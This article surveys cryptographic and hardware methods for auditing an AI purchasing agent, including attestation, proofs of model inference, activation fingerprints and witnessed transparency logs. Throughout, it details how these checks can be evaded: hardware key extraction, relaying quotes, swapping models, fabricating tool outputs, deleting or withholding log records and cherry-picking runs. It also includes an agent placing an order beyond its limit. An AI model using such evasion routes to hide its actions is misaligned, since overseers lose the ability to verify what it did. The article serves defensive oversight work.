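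Random sampling leaves another gap, because two machines with the same measurements can order 200 units and 150 units from the same prompt. According to Sokolov, the vendor would have to measure the sampling settings and the random number generator's initial state to make a run repeatable. Even that isn't always enough, because computers round each sum, so the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Processors that work in parallel may add in a different order each time, and a tiny difference can change which word comes next.

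### When the code is secret

A hash is of little use to an auditor who isn't allowed to see the program it was computed from. Vendors often treat their runtime and model as trade secrets, so the manufacturer could be certain that program D ran without knowing what D does.

One remedy is to bind an audit to the hash, much as Sadeghi and Stüble wanted a third party to certify properties. The vendor lets an auditor examine the code in confidence, and the auditor signs a statement about what the program with hash D does. Anyone who later receives a quote containing D can rely on that statement without reading the code. An auditor who has read only the source code must also confirm that it produces a program with hash D, for example by building it. Otherwise, the vendor could give the auditor source code for a different program from the one it runs.

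*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out such an arrangement for a public agency that scores grant applications with a secret model. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a manifest with the approved hashes of the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the runtime, and publishes the manifest in a transparency log. At each evaluation, a TEE produces

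A = Sign(M ‖ nonce ‖ timestamp),

where M is a chain of hashes over the components it has loaded. A verifier independent of the agency compares M with the manifest. Applicants never see the model, but the agency can't quietly change the prompt after reading their applications. This establishes consistency, since every applicant faced the approved configuration. Whether the approved configuration is fair depends on who examined it.

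The audit can also run inside a TEE. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) cites work in which a TEE helps certify a model's scores for accuracy, fairness or safety, with much less overhead than zero-knowledge proofs. The manufacturer could learn that the model with a given hash passed a given test without anyone outside the vendor seeing the weights. A test score doesn't show how the model behaves in situations that the test didn't include, and this gap is larger for a language model than for a function that writes log entries.

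### Attacks on the hardware

All of this assumes that the chip keeps its keys secret and its measurements correct. Researchers disclosed several cases in 2025 and 2026 where that assumption failed. Intel summarizes the first two, Battering RAM and WireTap, in a single notice. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended WireTap to newer memory. The 2026 findings are Fabricked, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*; the work by Shen and Qin; and *DDRop*, by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues.

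| Finding | Technology affected | Guarantee that failed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Protected memory stays private and unaltered | Physical |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX on older servers | Attestation keys stay secret, so nobody can forge quotes | Physical |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | The same, even on fully updated Intel machines; on AMD, keys inside a protected machine stay secret | Physical |
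| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Memory stays private and unaltered; reports are genuine | Control of the host's software and firmware |
| Shen and Qin (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan, its first generation | A report shows the true firmware version | Control of the host's software and firmware |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Memory contains the latest data; on TDX, reports are genuine | Control of the host's software and brief physical access |

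Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to these attacks. The Hacker News (2025) puts the equipment for Battering RAM at under $50 and for WireTap at about $1,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts the cost of DDRop at under $200.

The vendors' responses depend on whether an attack needs physical access. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM fall outside the guarantees of its memory encryption and that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It said that an integrity mode on some newer processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD similarly said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*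 (2025) that it plans no mitigation, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Both companies gave the same answer on DDRop. For Fabricked, which needs no physical access, AMD issued a CVE and firmware updates. It also published a security brief on the first of the two weaknesses that Shen and Qin combined.

Shen and Qin obtained the root secret from which AMD derives the key for every firmware version. Someone who has that secret for one chip can sign a report that lists the newest version, so updating the firmware does little to solve the problem. A report of fully updated firmware is no longer reliable evidence on that generation of processor, and a cautious auditor would refuse attestation reports from those processors.

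The chip makers' position on physical access is reasonable for the customer they had in mind, who rents a machine in a guarded data center and worries about the software on it. It fits the manufacturer's case badly because the vendor, whose honesty is in doubt, may own the server. Chuang and colleagues make the same objection about blockchain networks that use TEEs so that members needn't trust one another. They could use a key from one genuine machine to sign false statements for any machine, including one with no protection, so a vendor would need to break only one of its own processors.

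So the auditor needs to know which machine signed the quote and who physically controls it. Intel suggests that platform owners identify the certificates of the machines they control. Chuang and colleagues mention lists of approved processors and location checks, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes evidence of which data center a confidential virtual machine runs in. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organizations endorse machines, and considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. These measures are useful if the vendor rents from a cloud provider that has no stake in the vendor's dealings with the manufacturer. But they also require the manufacturer to trust the provider's staff and buildings again, which TEEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

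### A genuine quote from another machine

A vendor can also use two machines to cheat without breaking a chip. Machine A runs release 4.2 and the promised model in a TEE. Machine B runs a cheaper model and does the manufacturer's work. When a verifier sends B a nonce, B forwards it to A and returns A's quote. The quote's signature, measurements and nonce are all correct, but the quote describes A instead of B.

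Putting the hash of the outcome in the quote doesn't prevent this if A accepts any hash it receives. B could make up an outcome, send its hash to A, and get back a quote that covers both the hash and A's good state. Sokolov acknowledges in a later draft that a quote shows only that someone supplied the hash. Omega's design is better here because the measured system itself computes the hash of the result.

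On a live connection, the remedy is to bind the quote to the connection's own key:

data in the quote = H(connection's public key ‖ nonce)

If the private half of the key exists only inside A, B can pass messages along but can't read or change them. The software on A has to create the key itself and refuse to put anyone else's key in an attestation quote. Otherwise, B could send A its own key to include in the quote.

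*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TLSLatch, which attests that the server's temporary key for the session originated inside the protected machine and holds back outgoing traffic until that check succeeds. Existing applications and certificates need no changes. *PRA-TLS* (2026) uses the machine's identity instead. One protected component encrypts the verifier's nonce under a key that only components on the same machine can derive, and another must decrypt it. If the request has gone to a different machine, decryption fails.

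SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding evidence to an encrypted connection. None stopped a relay attack in which the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. An IETF working group is now building formal verification into its standards for attested connections. The report predates TLSLatch and *PRA-TLS*, so it doesn't show that either fails, but it is a good reason to want independent analysis before relying on them.

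Because the manufacturer's auditor usually has stored records and no live connection, the quote should cover the public half of `k-3`, and release 4.2 should sign only records of calls it made itself. Sokolov's experiment bound the outcome but not the key that signs the records. If the key were also bound, a record that B made up would need a signature that only the software on A can produce. The vendor could still send the manufacturer's real work to B and have A make a separate, genuine stock query just to produce a record. That record would be accurate about A's query but would not describe B's work.

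## Proofs that a given model produced a given output

The two-machine trick works because a quote describes a machine. The auditor could instead test the output against the promised model, wherever the vendor computed it. The claim to test is:

y = F(W, x, r)

Here x is the prompt, W is the model's weights and y is the output. A language model writes in short units called tokens, usually picking each one at random from the likely options, and the seed r fixes those picks. F is the whole calculation that produces y from x, W and r. If a cheaper model wrote the order, the claim will normally be false for the promised weights.

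| Method | What the vendor commits to | What the auditor needs | Cheats it can catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succinct proof | The weights once, then every step of each calculation | The commitment, prompt, output and proof | Any departure from the agreed calculation | Tens of times the cost of running the model |
| Activation fingerprint | A few intermediate values for each output | The weights, prompt and output | A different model or prompt | A few bytes per token, and a rerun by the auditor |
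| Re-execution | The prompt, seed and output | The weights and comparable software | A different model, setting or choice of token | A rerun by the auditor |

Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of a closed model never have its weights. Fingerprints and reruns therefore suit open models, or closed models whose weights are shown to an auditor in confidence.

### How a succinct proof works

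A *succinct* proof lets someone check a long calculation with less work than repeating it. A *zero-knowledge* proof also hides private inputs such as the model's weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that people often say "zero-knowledge" when they only mean succinct.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a prover that does not hide the weights. For the purchasing agent's model it would work like this:

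1. The vendor hashes the weights into one short commitment and publishes it. If the model is open, anyone can recompute the commitment.
2. The vendor runs the model in whole-number arithmetic and commits to the intermediate values. A 16,384-token text and a model with 32 billion parameters give about 600 billion of them.
3. The prover writes the rules of the calculation as equations between polynomials. Functions without a simple formula become tables, and the prover shows that each input and output appear together in the right table.
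4. The verifier checks the equations at random points instead of everywhere.

Checking random points is enough because two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree at no more than d points. If the verifier picks a point at random from N numbers, a false equation passes with a probability of at most d/N. Most of Sable's random points come from a set of about 2^124 numbers. The prover derives these points from a hash of the proof so far, so the auditor can check the order months later and doesn't have to take part during the run, unlike the notary in a web proof.

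Sable calculates with remainders after division by p = 2,130,706,433 because small numbers make the prover fast. But two whole numbers that differ by p have the same remainder, so a vendor could pass off a wrong result as correct. Solberg therefore limits the true values at every step so that they stay too small to wrap around.

A vendor could still serve the customer from one machine and make the proof on another. It would gain nothing, because it must run the promised model in full to make the proof, and the proven output must match the one the customer received.

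### What the proofs cost

Early proofs of language model outputs were very slow. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. The table compares zkLLM, from 2024, with Sable and FlashProve, a recent system from Anthropic. The figures for all three come from Solberg, whose own system competes with the other two.

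| System | Model | Tokens | GPU | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion, of which a token uses about 16 billion | 24 prompts of 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | No |
| Sable | The same | 16,384 | The same | 397.5 s | No |

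Sable was 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM per parameter and token, though part of the gain comes from a newer GPU. Proving still took 41 to 50 times as long as running the same whole-number model and, in the 4,096-token case, about 90 times as long as running an ordinary fast version. Song cites FlashProve as taking 71 to 93 times as long as a fast server needs to process the prompt.

Provers that run on ordinary processors are much further behind. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a prover called DeepProve took 526 seconds on 32 processor threads to prove 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each half-layer separately, with each proof under 4 KB, but its timings only cover model widths up to 768, while one of the models Solberg tested is 2,048 wide and has 48 layers.

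At the GPU prices Solberg uses, a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. If an agent queried its model 200 times at that length, the proofs would take over five hours of GPU time, cost about $13 and fill about 26 GiB. A vendor would more likely prove only the step that placed the order. Checking one proof takes 19 seconds on a single processor core, compared with 1.9 seconds to run the model on the GPU, but the auditor needs neither the GPU nor the weights.

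The three systems also differ in what they prove. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, the stopping rule and the random choices, whose seed depends on a number the customer supplied. If the vendor picked the seed, it could try seeds until the model chose a supplier that pays commission, and each attempt would still be a correct run. By default, FlashProve proves only one token, the most likely one after the given text, and doesn't check random choices.

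Sable's lack of secrecy is a serious limitation for closed models, because about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights.

The vendor also has to serve the whole-number version of the model, because that is the version the proof covers. In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, this version's most likely next token differed from the original model's at 13.7% of positions. Benchmark scores fell less, from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on school mathematics problems.

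### Proving a sample of the calculation

Checking only part of the run can take much less time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the vendor commits to every intermediate value, then reveals those along a sampled path through the network. With Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds.

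Song's design also samples, and it works with the floating-point model that the vendor really serves. Software records the run, and the prover later proves that randomly selected blocks are correct to within a rounding tolerance. If a share σ of the blocks is wrong, k independent samples hit at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − σ)^k

Sampling ten blocks finds a wrong one 99.9% of the time if half the blocks are wrong, but less than 10% of the time if 1% are wrong.

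Sampling is therefore good at detecting a switch to a cheaper model, which makes nearly every block wrong, but bad at detecting one altered word. Under Song's default settings, a vendor could replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. Song argues that the cheats that save a provider money are coarse, such as switching models or skipping layers. But an agent's operator may have other motives. Changing a figure from 200 to 2,000 alters very few tokens and saves no computing, and Song explicitly excludes such changes from the guarantee.

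The prototype also still needs a lot of computation, taking 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The proof that this version keeps the weights hidden is unfinished.

### Fingerprints of a model's activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces numbers called activations, which depend on the model's weights and all the text so far. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) stores the 128 largest activations of the last layer once every 32 tokens, packed into a polynomial. An auditor with the same weights runs the prompt and the reply through the model and compares the resulting activations with the stored ones. Because the auditor can process the whole text at once, checking typically handles 3 to 5 times as many tokens a second as generating the reply.

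According to Karvonen and colleagues, such fingerprints take about 5 to 20 bytes per token. In its own tests, *TOPLOC* detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues, who propose a rival method, found that it misses some small changes. Because TOPLOC uses a single threshold for all models, it fails to detect some *quantization* (storing numbers with fewer bits to save money). Their own fingerprint uses random projections of the activations and detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from two tokens.

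A matching fingerprint shows that the promised model could have processed this text, but not that it generated it. If an employee of the vendor types "I ordered 200", or a cheap model generates it, the vendor can run the promised model over the finished text once and submit a matching fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues therefore call fingerprints a proof of "reconstructability", not of authentic generation. The auditor has to check the word choices themselves to find out whether the promised model would have made them.

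### Why an exact rerun fails

Running the model again on the recorded prompt and comparing the text can fail to confirm a genuine output. Using the same seed repeats the random picks but doesn't remove the rounding differences described earlier. Even a model that always takes the most likely token can vary, because a busy server groups requests differently over time, which changes the order of its additions. Once a rounding difference changes one token, the model generates every later token from a different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a 235-billion-parameter model, always taking the most likely token, produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs of one prompt.

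One solution is to hold constant everything that affects rounding. *EigenAI* (Patankar, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) runs a deterministic model server on a fixed type of GPU. The operator signs the request and response, and anyone who disputes the result can have it run again. A false result carries a financial penalty. The auditor can require an exact match, but every operator has to use the same hardware and software.

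### Setting a tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues instead accept small differences and measure them. The auditor does not generate a new text. It feeds in the vendor's text and works out, at each position, which token it would have picked with the same seed. The model gives each possible token i a score ℓᵢ, and the seed gives it a random number gᵢ. With T as the setting for how much randomness to allow, the pick is the token with the highest total:

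zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

The divergence at that position is the auditor's highest total minus the total of the token the vendor reported. Suppose T is 1, and the auditor gets 5.00 + 0.30 = 5.30 for "200" and 4.10 + 1.19 = 5.29 for "150". If the vendor reported "150", the divergence is 0.01, which rounding could explain. A divergence of 3 would suggest a different model, seed or setting. In tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly.

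To set the threshold, the auditor collects known honest runs, averages the divergence over batches of tokens, and measures how much those averages vary. If 1% of honest batches exceed the threshold, 10,000 honest batches will raise about 100 false alarms. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more cheating. Honest batches vary more when the auditor accepts several types of GPU. With A100 and H200 machines pooled, the test on a Qwen3 model could not reliably distinguish a randomness setting of 1.1 from the promised 1.0.

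With the shared seed, 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly. However, a tool call that places an order may have only 30 tokens. The auditor can pool many calls, but the result then describes how the vendor usually runs the model and is weak evidence about the order for 200. A dishonest vendor could also exploit the near-tie above by choosing "150" and staying within the tolerance.

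These checks still help catch honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues mention an evaluation of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some reached only 61–72% similarity to the reference in how the model called tools. For an open model, a customer can set the randomness to zero and run such spot checks today without the provider's help.

### Certificates that an action meets a rule

An auditor may care less about which model proposed an action than about whether the action was allowed. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that, before an agent carries out an action, it attach a proof that the action meets a stated rule. The prover commits to the data the rule concerns, and the verifier needs the rule and the proof but not the model.

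The method turns the rule into a formula that is zero if the action complies and positive otherwise. "Equals" becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose the rule is that the order must be for 200 units and go to supplier 3 or supplier 5. With q for the quantity and s for the supplier, the formula is:

(q − 200)² + (s − 3)²·(s − 5)²

For 200 units from supplier 3, the calculation gives 0. For 2,000 units, it gives 1,800², or 3,240,000, so no valid certificate can be produced. A succinct proof then shows that the result is zero, and can keep q and s private.

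Rules can also require the steps behind a number. In Gabbay's example, a certificate that 2² = 4 has to contain the earlier steps 2¹ = 2 and 2⁰ = 1, and it fails without them even though the answer is correct. A weekly limit could work the same way, with each order adding to the last certified total. That would stop an agent from splitting 400 units into two permitted orders, as long as the vendor includes every order.

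Gabbay outlines the approach and leaves many deployment questions open. He stresses that a certificate does not show that the rule is the right one. Like the authorization proofs of Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, a certificate also can't constrain what the runtime does afterwards.

### Proof of Execution

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, try to close that gap by tying the permission, the action and the data needed to replay it into one object. It has three parts. The contract C states who may do what, under which policy and until when. The event stream T is a chain of signed records. The replay context R holds the versions, settings, seeds and outside data that the run depended on. A validator accepts the object if it is well formed and passes five checks:

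- a valid contract authorized the run from the start;
- a gateway allowed each action that had an effect, within the contract's limits;
- no action with an effect follows a refusal in the same branch of the run;
- the hashes and signatures in the event stream verify;
- the hashes of the replay data match R.

If the vendor's gateway refused an order for 2,000 units and the stream shows the order going out anyway, the third check fails. An auditor who replays the run uses the recorded 412 and doesn't ask the supplier again. Replay also assumes that the software produces exactly the same results each time, so a model server whose rounding varies would need its output recorded as well.

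Despite its name, this is mainly a structured set of signed records and not a mathematical proof of a calculation. Rhodes and Kang show that an accepted object can break their guarantees only if a signature was forged, two inputs have the same hash, or the deployment failed, for example by not recording an action. They assume nobody has compromised the gateway's or the recorder's keys, so the manufacturer would want somebody other than the vendor to run at least one of the two. Only the component that carries out approved actions should have the credentials for them, which makes unrecorded actions harder.

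The scheme adds little overhead because it doesn't require proof that the model's arithmetic was done correctly. In a single-machine prototype by the authors' company, it added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal run and 4.4% to batches of parallel work. Planted instructions can still mislead the agent, but the scheme limits its actions to those the contract allows.

### A correct calculation of "412" without a query

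Succinct proofs, fingerprints and reruns all take the prompt as given. Suppose the vendor's runtime never contacts the supplier and writes `{"quantity":412,"sku":"A-17"}` into the prompt as if a tool had returned it. The promised model then reports 412 units in stock. The proof verifies, the fingerprint matches and a rerun gives the same words. All three checks would also pass if the model invented the 412 with no tool output in its prompt, like the delivery date in the earlier example. Song lists the truth of outside tool outputs among the things his system does not protect.

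*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* distinguishes computational integrity, which means that the output came from running the program on the input, from data integrity, which means that the program fetched its data from the stated source. To check data integrity, the auditor needs the supplier's receipt or a web proof and has to match it to the prompt, as VET does. If the vendor keeps the prompt secret, the auditor can't make this comparison directly, so the proof of the model's calculation has to include it.

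## Missing records, false order and backdating

The auditor may have genuine, correctly signed records of the stock query and the order for 200 units and still not know that the agent placed a second order an hour later. Premise 4 of the earlier argument requires the software to record everything, but each signature covers only one record, so no number of valid signatures can show that the set is complete.

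### A chain of five records

Suppose the agent's records for one day are the stock query (r₁), the order for 200 units (r₂), a second order for 200 that broke the limit (r₃), a delivery query (r₄) and an invoice (r₅). In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

The chain starts from h₀ = 0. If somebody changes the 200 in r₃ to 20, h₃ changes, and so do h₄ and h₅. They no longer match the stored hashes, so the check fails at record 3.

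The vendor can avoid this by deleting r₃ altogether and recomputing the rest:

h₃′ = H(h₂ ‖ r₄)

h₄′ = H(h₃′ ‖ r₅)

This is a valid chain of four records. If the vendor holds `k-3`, it can also sign the recomputed entries. Dropping r₅ is even easier, because the first four entries need no changes.

To detect the deletion, the auditor needs a *witness*, a party outside the vendor's control that regularly stores the number of records and the latest hash. If the witness stored 5 and h₅ that evening, the auditor can see that a chain of four is missing a record. The vendor could add a harmless record to bring the count back to five, but the last hash would still differ from h₅. But if the witness last stored these values after r₂, they wouldn't reveal the deletion, because r₁ and r₂ haven't changed.

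Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a free Python package by Brian Kuan that runs inside the agent and keeps such a chain. Kuan plans to fund it by running a witness service, so he benefits if people believe that a chain needs a witness. The four-record chain shows that it does need one, but a witness run by the vendor itself would prove nothing to the manufacturer.

### Merkle trees and their proofs

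To check an early entry against the latest hash in a chain, the auditor has to recompute every later entry. Transparency logs avoid this by arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define one for public logs of website certificates and give an example with seven entries. The log hashes each entry to get a leaf, L₁ to L₇, and then hashes neighbors together until a single value, the root, remains:

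P₁₂ = H(L₁ ‖ L₂), P₃₄ = H(L₃ ‖ L₄), P₅₆ = H(L₅ ‖ L₆)

Q = H(P₁₂ ‖ P₃₄), R = H(P₅₆ ‖ L₇)

root = H(Q ‖ R)

The log puts a 0 byte in front of each entry and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the tree. The proof for entry 4 consists of L₃, P₁₂ and R. The auditor hashes the entry to get L₄, combines it with L₃ to get P₃₄, combines that with P₁₂ to get Q, and combines Q with R to get the root. If that root matches one the auditor already trusts, the entry is in the log. Each extra hash doubles the number of entries a proof can cover, so a proof for one record among a million needs about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

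A *consistency proof* shows that a newer tree contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. For the trees with three and seven entries, the proof is L₃, L₄, P₁₂ and R. The auditor computes the old root, H(P₁₂ ‖ L₃), then uses all four values to compute the new one. Since P₁₂ and L₃ go into both roots, the first three entries must be the same. For a million entries, the proof has at most 21 hashes. If a vendor deleted r₃ after somebody had saved a root covering it, the vendor couldn't produce this proof.

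### One log, two histories

A log's operator could keep two trees, one that includes the second order and one that omits it, and show the first to the supplier and the other to the auditor. Each tree would grow consistently and pass every check. Laurie and colleagues accept that a log's operator can evade their auditing mechanisms this way, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

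Witness signatures reduce the trust required. The log signs a *checkpoint*, which contains the log's current size and root. The specification *tlog checkpoint* forbids a log from signing two checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect. If the supplier and the auditor compare checkpoints and find such a pair, the log's signatures on them are evidence that it broke this rule.

Readers seldom compare the checkpoints they receive, so witnesses do it for them. A witness stores the last checkpoint it accepted from the log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Under *tlog cosignature*, readers can require signatures from a quorum of witnesses before they trust an inclusion proof.

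A witness's signature means only that this witness has not seen a second history. Its first signature on a log means very little, because it had no earlier version to compare. If the supplier and the auditor rely on entirely different witnesses, the log can show each group a different tree, so a shared list of witnesses is safer. When readers require q signatures from the same n witnesses, any two quorums share at least 2q − n members, and those members would have to sign both histories for both to be accepted. With three signatures out of five, one dishonest witness could be enough. With four out of five, it takes three, but the log then can't get a quorum if two witnesses are offline.

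### Checkpoints from a private log

The vendor may not want its records in a public log, even as hashes, and registering thousands of them a day takes time and money. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) proposes that the vendor keep the log itself and send only the checkpoints to witnesses. It is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard.

Each checkpoint commits to the current log and repeats the size and commitment from the previous checkpoint. A witness must check that the repeated values match the last checkpoint it accepted. If they don't match, it must refuse to sign and treat the mismatch as evidence of tampering, not as an error to retry. The vendor must also declare the longest interval between checkpoints, so that a missing one is noticeable. Entries made since the last witnessed checkpoint have no more protection than entries in an ordinary log.

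This reveals the log's size and the timing of its updates, but none of its contents. However, a witness that never saw the entries can't look one up, so the auditor depends on the vendor to produce each entry and its proof. Some services timestamp a checkpoint without comparing it with earlier ones, which shows when the checkpoint existed but not that the vendor has kept a single history. Mih also acknowledges that even a perfectly witnessed log doesn't show that the vendor entered every record or that the vendor has no other log.

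### Where records go missing

Witnesses protect what is already in the log. A record can be missing for four reasons, and each needs a different remedy:

| Gap | Example | What could expose or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The action was never recorded | The agent orders over a connection that the recorder doesn't see | Blocking every other route; the supplier's own records |
| The record never reached the log | The runtime signs a record of the second order and the vendor deletes it | Witnessed checkpoints soon after each action; the supplier's own records |
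| The log's operator didn't return it | A search returns ten of twenty matching receipts | A complete download of the log; searches of several logs |
| The vendor dropped the whole run | The vendor runs the agent twenty times and shows the result it likes | Registering each run before its outcome is known |

### Actions that nobody recorded

Gupta claims that an agent in his design "cannot perform an undetected operation", since every valid tool call must pass through the wrapper that obtains its signed receipt. This argument covers only valid calls, because the signing service cannot refuse a call that never reaches it.

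Gupta's test agents could search, edit files and run code. When such an agent runs a program, the receipt contains a hash of the program and a hash of its output. If the program connects directly to the supplier and places an order, the order has no receipt of its own. The claim is true only if every outside connection passes through the recorder. To ensure this, the vendor would have to block all other network connections, including those of any program the agent starts, and give the supplier's credentials only to the recorder.

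The test results don't establish the claim either. Over 150 episodes, signed receipts allowed a perfect reconstruction of the agent's actions in 85% of cases, compared with 73% for ordinary log monitoring. Gupta doesn't break down the remaining 15%, so missing receipts may or may not be the cause. The figures also need some caution because the text and table disagree. The text reports a 12.4% cut in detection time compared with log monitoring, but the table shows a fall from 21.8 to 11.9 seconds, which is 45%. The false alarm rate is below 7% in the text but 9% in the table.

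Another approach is to put the recorder on the owner's computer. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete record of what agents do on their hardware, and presents PunkGo, a program that keeps one in a Merkle tree. PunkGo is an ordinary program that runs on top of the operating system, although Zhang calls it a kernel and Figuera mistakenly describes the design as able to observe every action at the kernel level. The agent performs an action and then submits an account of it. PunkGo checks the submission's permissions and format and records it, but doesn't check whether the account is true. If an agent edits a file and submits nothing, the record will have no entry for the edit, unless something else confines the agent. Zhang makes whoever runs the agent responsible for confining it.

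Zhang's completeness guarantee covers only submitted actions that are within the agent's permissions and resource budget. In one test, 15 permitted actions produced records, while five forbidden ones were refused and not logged. An auditor would probably want to know about those five attempts, and Zhang suggests recording refusals as an optional extension.

PunkGo also can't withstand someone with administrator rights, who could stop it, edit the stored events and rebuild the tree. In another test, Zhang altered the third of five events without going through the program, and verification failed as intended. But Zhang did not then rebuild the tree, which is how the vendor produced a valid chain of four. Zhang excludes attackers with administrator rights from the threat model. That is reasonable for someone monitoring an agent on their own laptop, since they have no reason to deceive themselves,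 but it would not be for a vendor's server.

Zhang mentions comparing the agent's submissions with the operating system's own trace of system calls as a possible way to find undeclared actions. A file edit would appear in the trace even if the agent didn't report it. But a single agent action can involve many system calls, and matching calls to actions is still a research problem.

When the supplier signs, the manufacturer no longer has to rely on the vendor's recorder, but only for calls to services that issue receipts. If the manufacturer finds no receipts in Sello, it can't tell whether the agent did nothing or worked through services that don't take part. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and considers it the protocol's most fundamental limitation. He sketches a partial remedy in which the agent's token names a few services that must publish a "heartbeat" receipt every few seconds,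 whether or not the agent has called them. A missing heartbeat would suggest that someone was blocking receipts. The operator might be able to drop the heartbeats too, so Figuera suggests sending some directly to the owner. Heartbeats would still not reveal an order placed with a supplier that isn't on the list.

### Records withheld from the log

If the runtime recorded the second order but the vendor never submitted the record, the log is still intact and the proofs still verify. Numbering the records consecutively helps a little, because a jump from 816 to 818 is suspicious, but a vendor that holds the key can renumber the records before submitting them.

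The timing of submission matters more. Mih recommends adding each entry as soon as the record exists, because a vendor that assembles the log at the end of the month can omit any record without later checks detecting it. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, the vendor has at most ten minutes to decide to hide the second order. A runtime that adds records automatically would leave the vendor no time to do so, and process attestation could show that release 4.2 is such a runtime.

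Ordinary bookkeeping may be the best safeguard against missing order records. If the log shows one order for 200 units but the supplier has delivered and invoiced 400, the manufacturer can see without cryptography that a record is missing. Queries produce no deliveries or invoices, so gaps in the record of what the agent read are harder to find.

### Logged records that a search doesn't return

An inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the log, but the manufacturer also needs to know whether it has received every matching receipt. If twenty receipts exist and a search returns ten, all ten will pass verification. Receipts can be missing from the results without any dishonesty. According to Figuera, the search index may omit entries that the log contains, and the owner may search one log when some receipts are in another. Sigstore Rekor, the public log that Sello uses as its reference,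 doesn't index arbitrary header fields, so searching it by token may require extra software.

He lists three remedies:

- **A signed statement of completeness.** The log's operator signs a statement that the results include every match as of a given log size. The statement could be false, but if another matching receipt turns up, the signature is evidence of the lie.
- **A full download.** The owner copies the log and searches the copy. The log's operator can't leave anything out, because the owner can recompute the root from all the entries and compare it with the witnessed one. A million Sello receipts come to about 467 MB, which is manageable, but a log shared by thousands of companies could be far larger.
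- **Several logs.** The supplier sends each receipt to independent logs and the owner searches them all. To hide a receipt, every log that received it would have to take part.

Sello's first version provides none of these remedies. By its own description, its search tool for Rekor helps users find receipts but does not prove that there are no others. A manufacturer that needs a complete set for a regulator would have to add one itself. The full download requires the least trust.

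### Runs that nobody publishes

Even a complete record of one run can mislead if the vendor chose that run from many. Grigor and colleagues include this in their threat model for VET, in which the host may suppress, delay or selectively disclose outputs. VET's guarantees cover only the outputs the host eventually delivers.

A vendor can make a useless agent look skilled by choosing which runs to publish. If it runs 1,000 trading agents that each have an even chance of a profit in any week, there is about a 62% chance that at least one makes a profit ten weeks in a row. The vendor could publish only that agent's trades, with a valid proof for every one. If the purchasing agent picks a supplier that pays commission one time in ten, a vendor that runs the task twenty times has an 88% chance of getting at least one such run to present.

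The remedy is to register runs before anyone knows their results. The manufacturer could give each task a number and require release 4.2 to log the start of a run under that number before it first queries the model. Twenty starts for one task would be obvious, as would a start without a result. The vendor could still rehearse on another machine with other software, but the registered run might come out differently.

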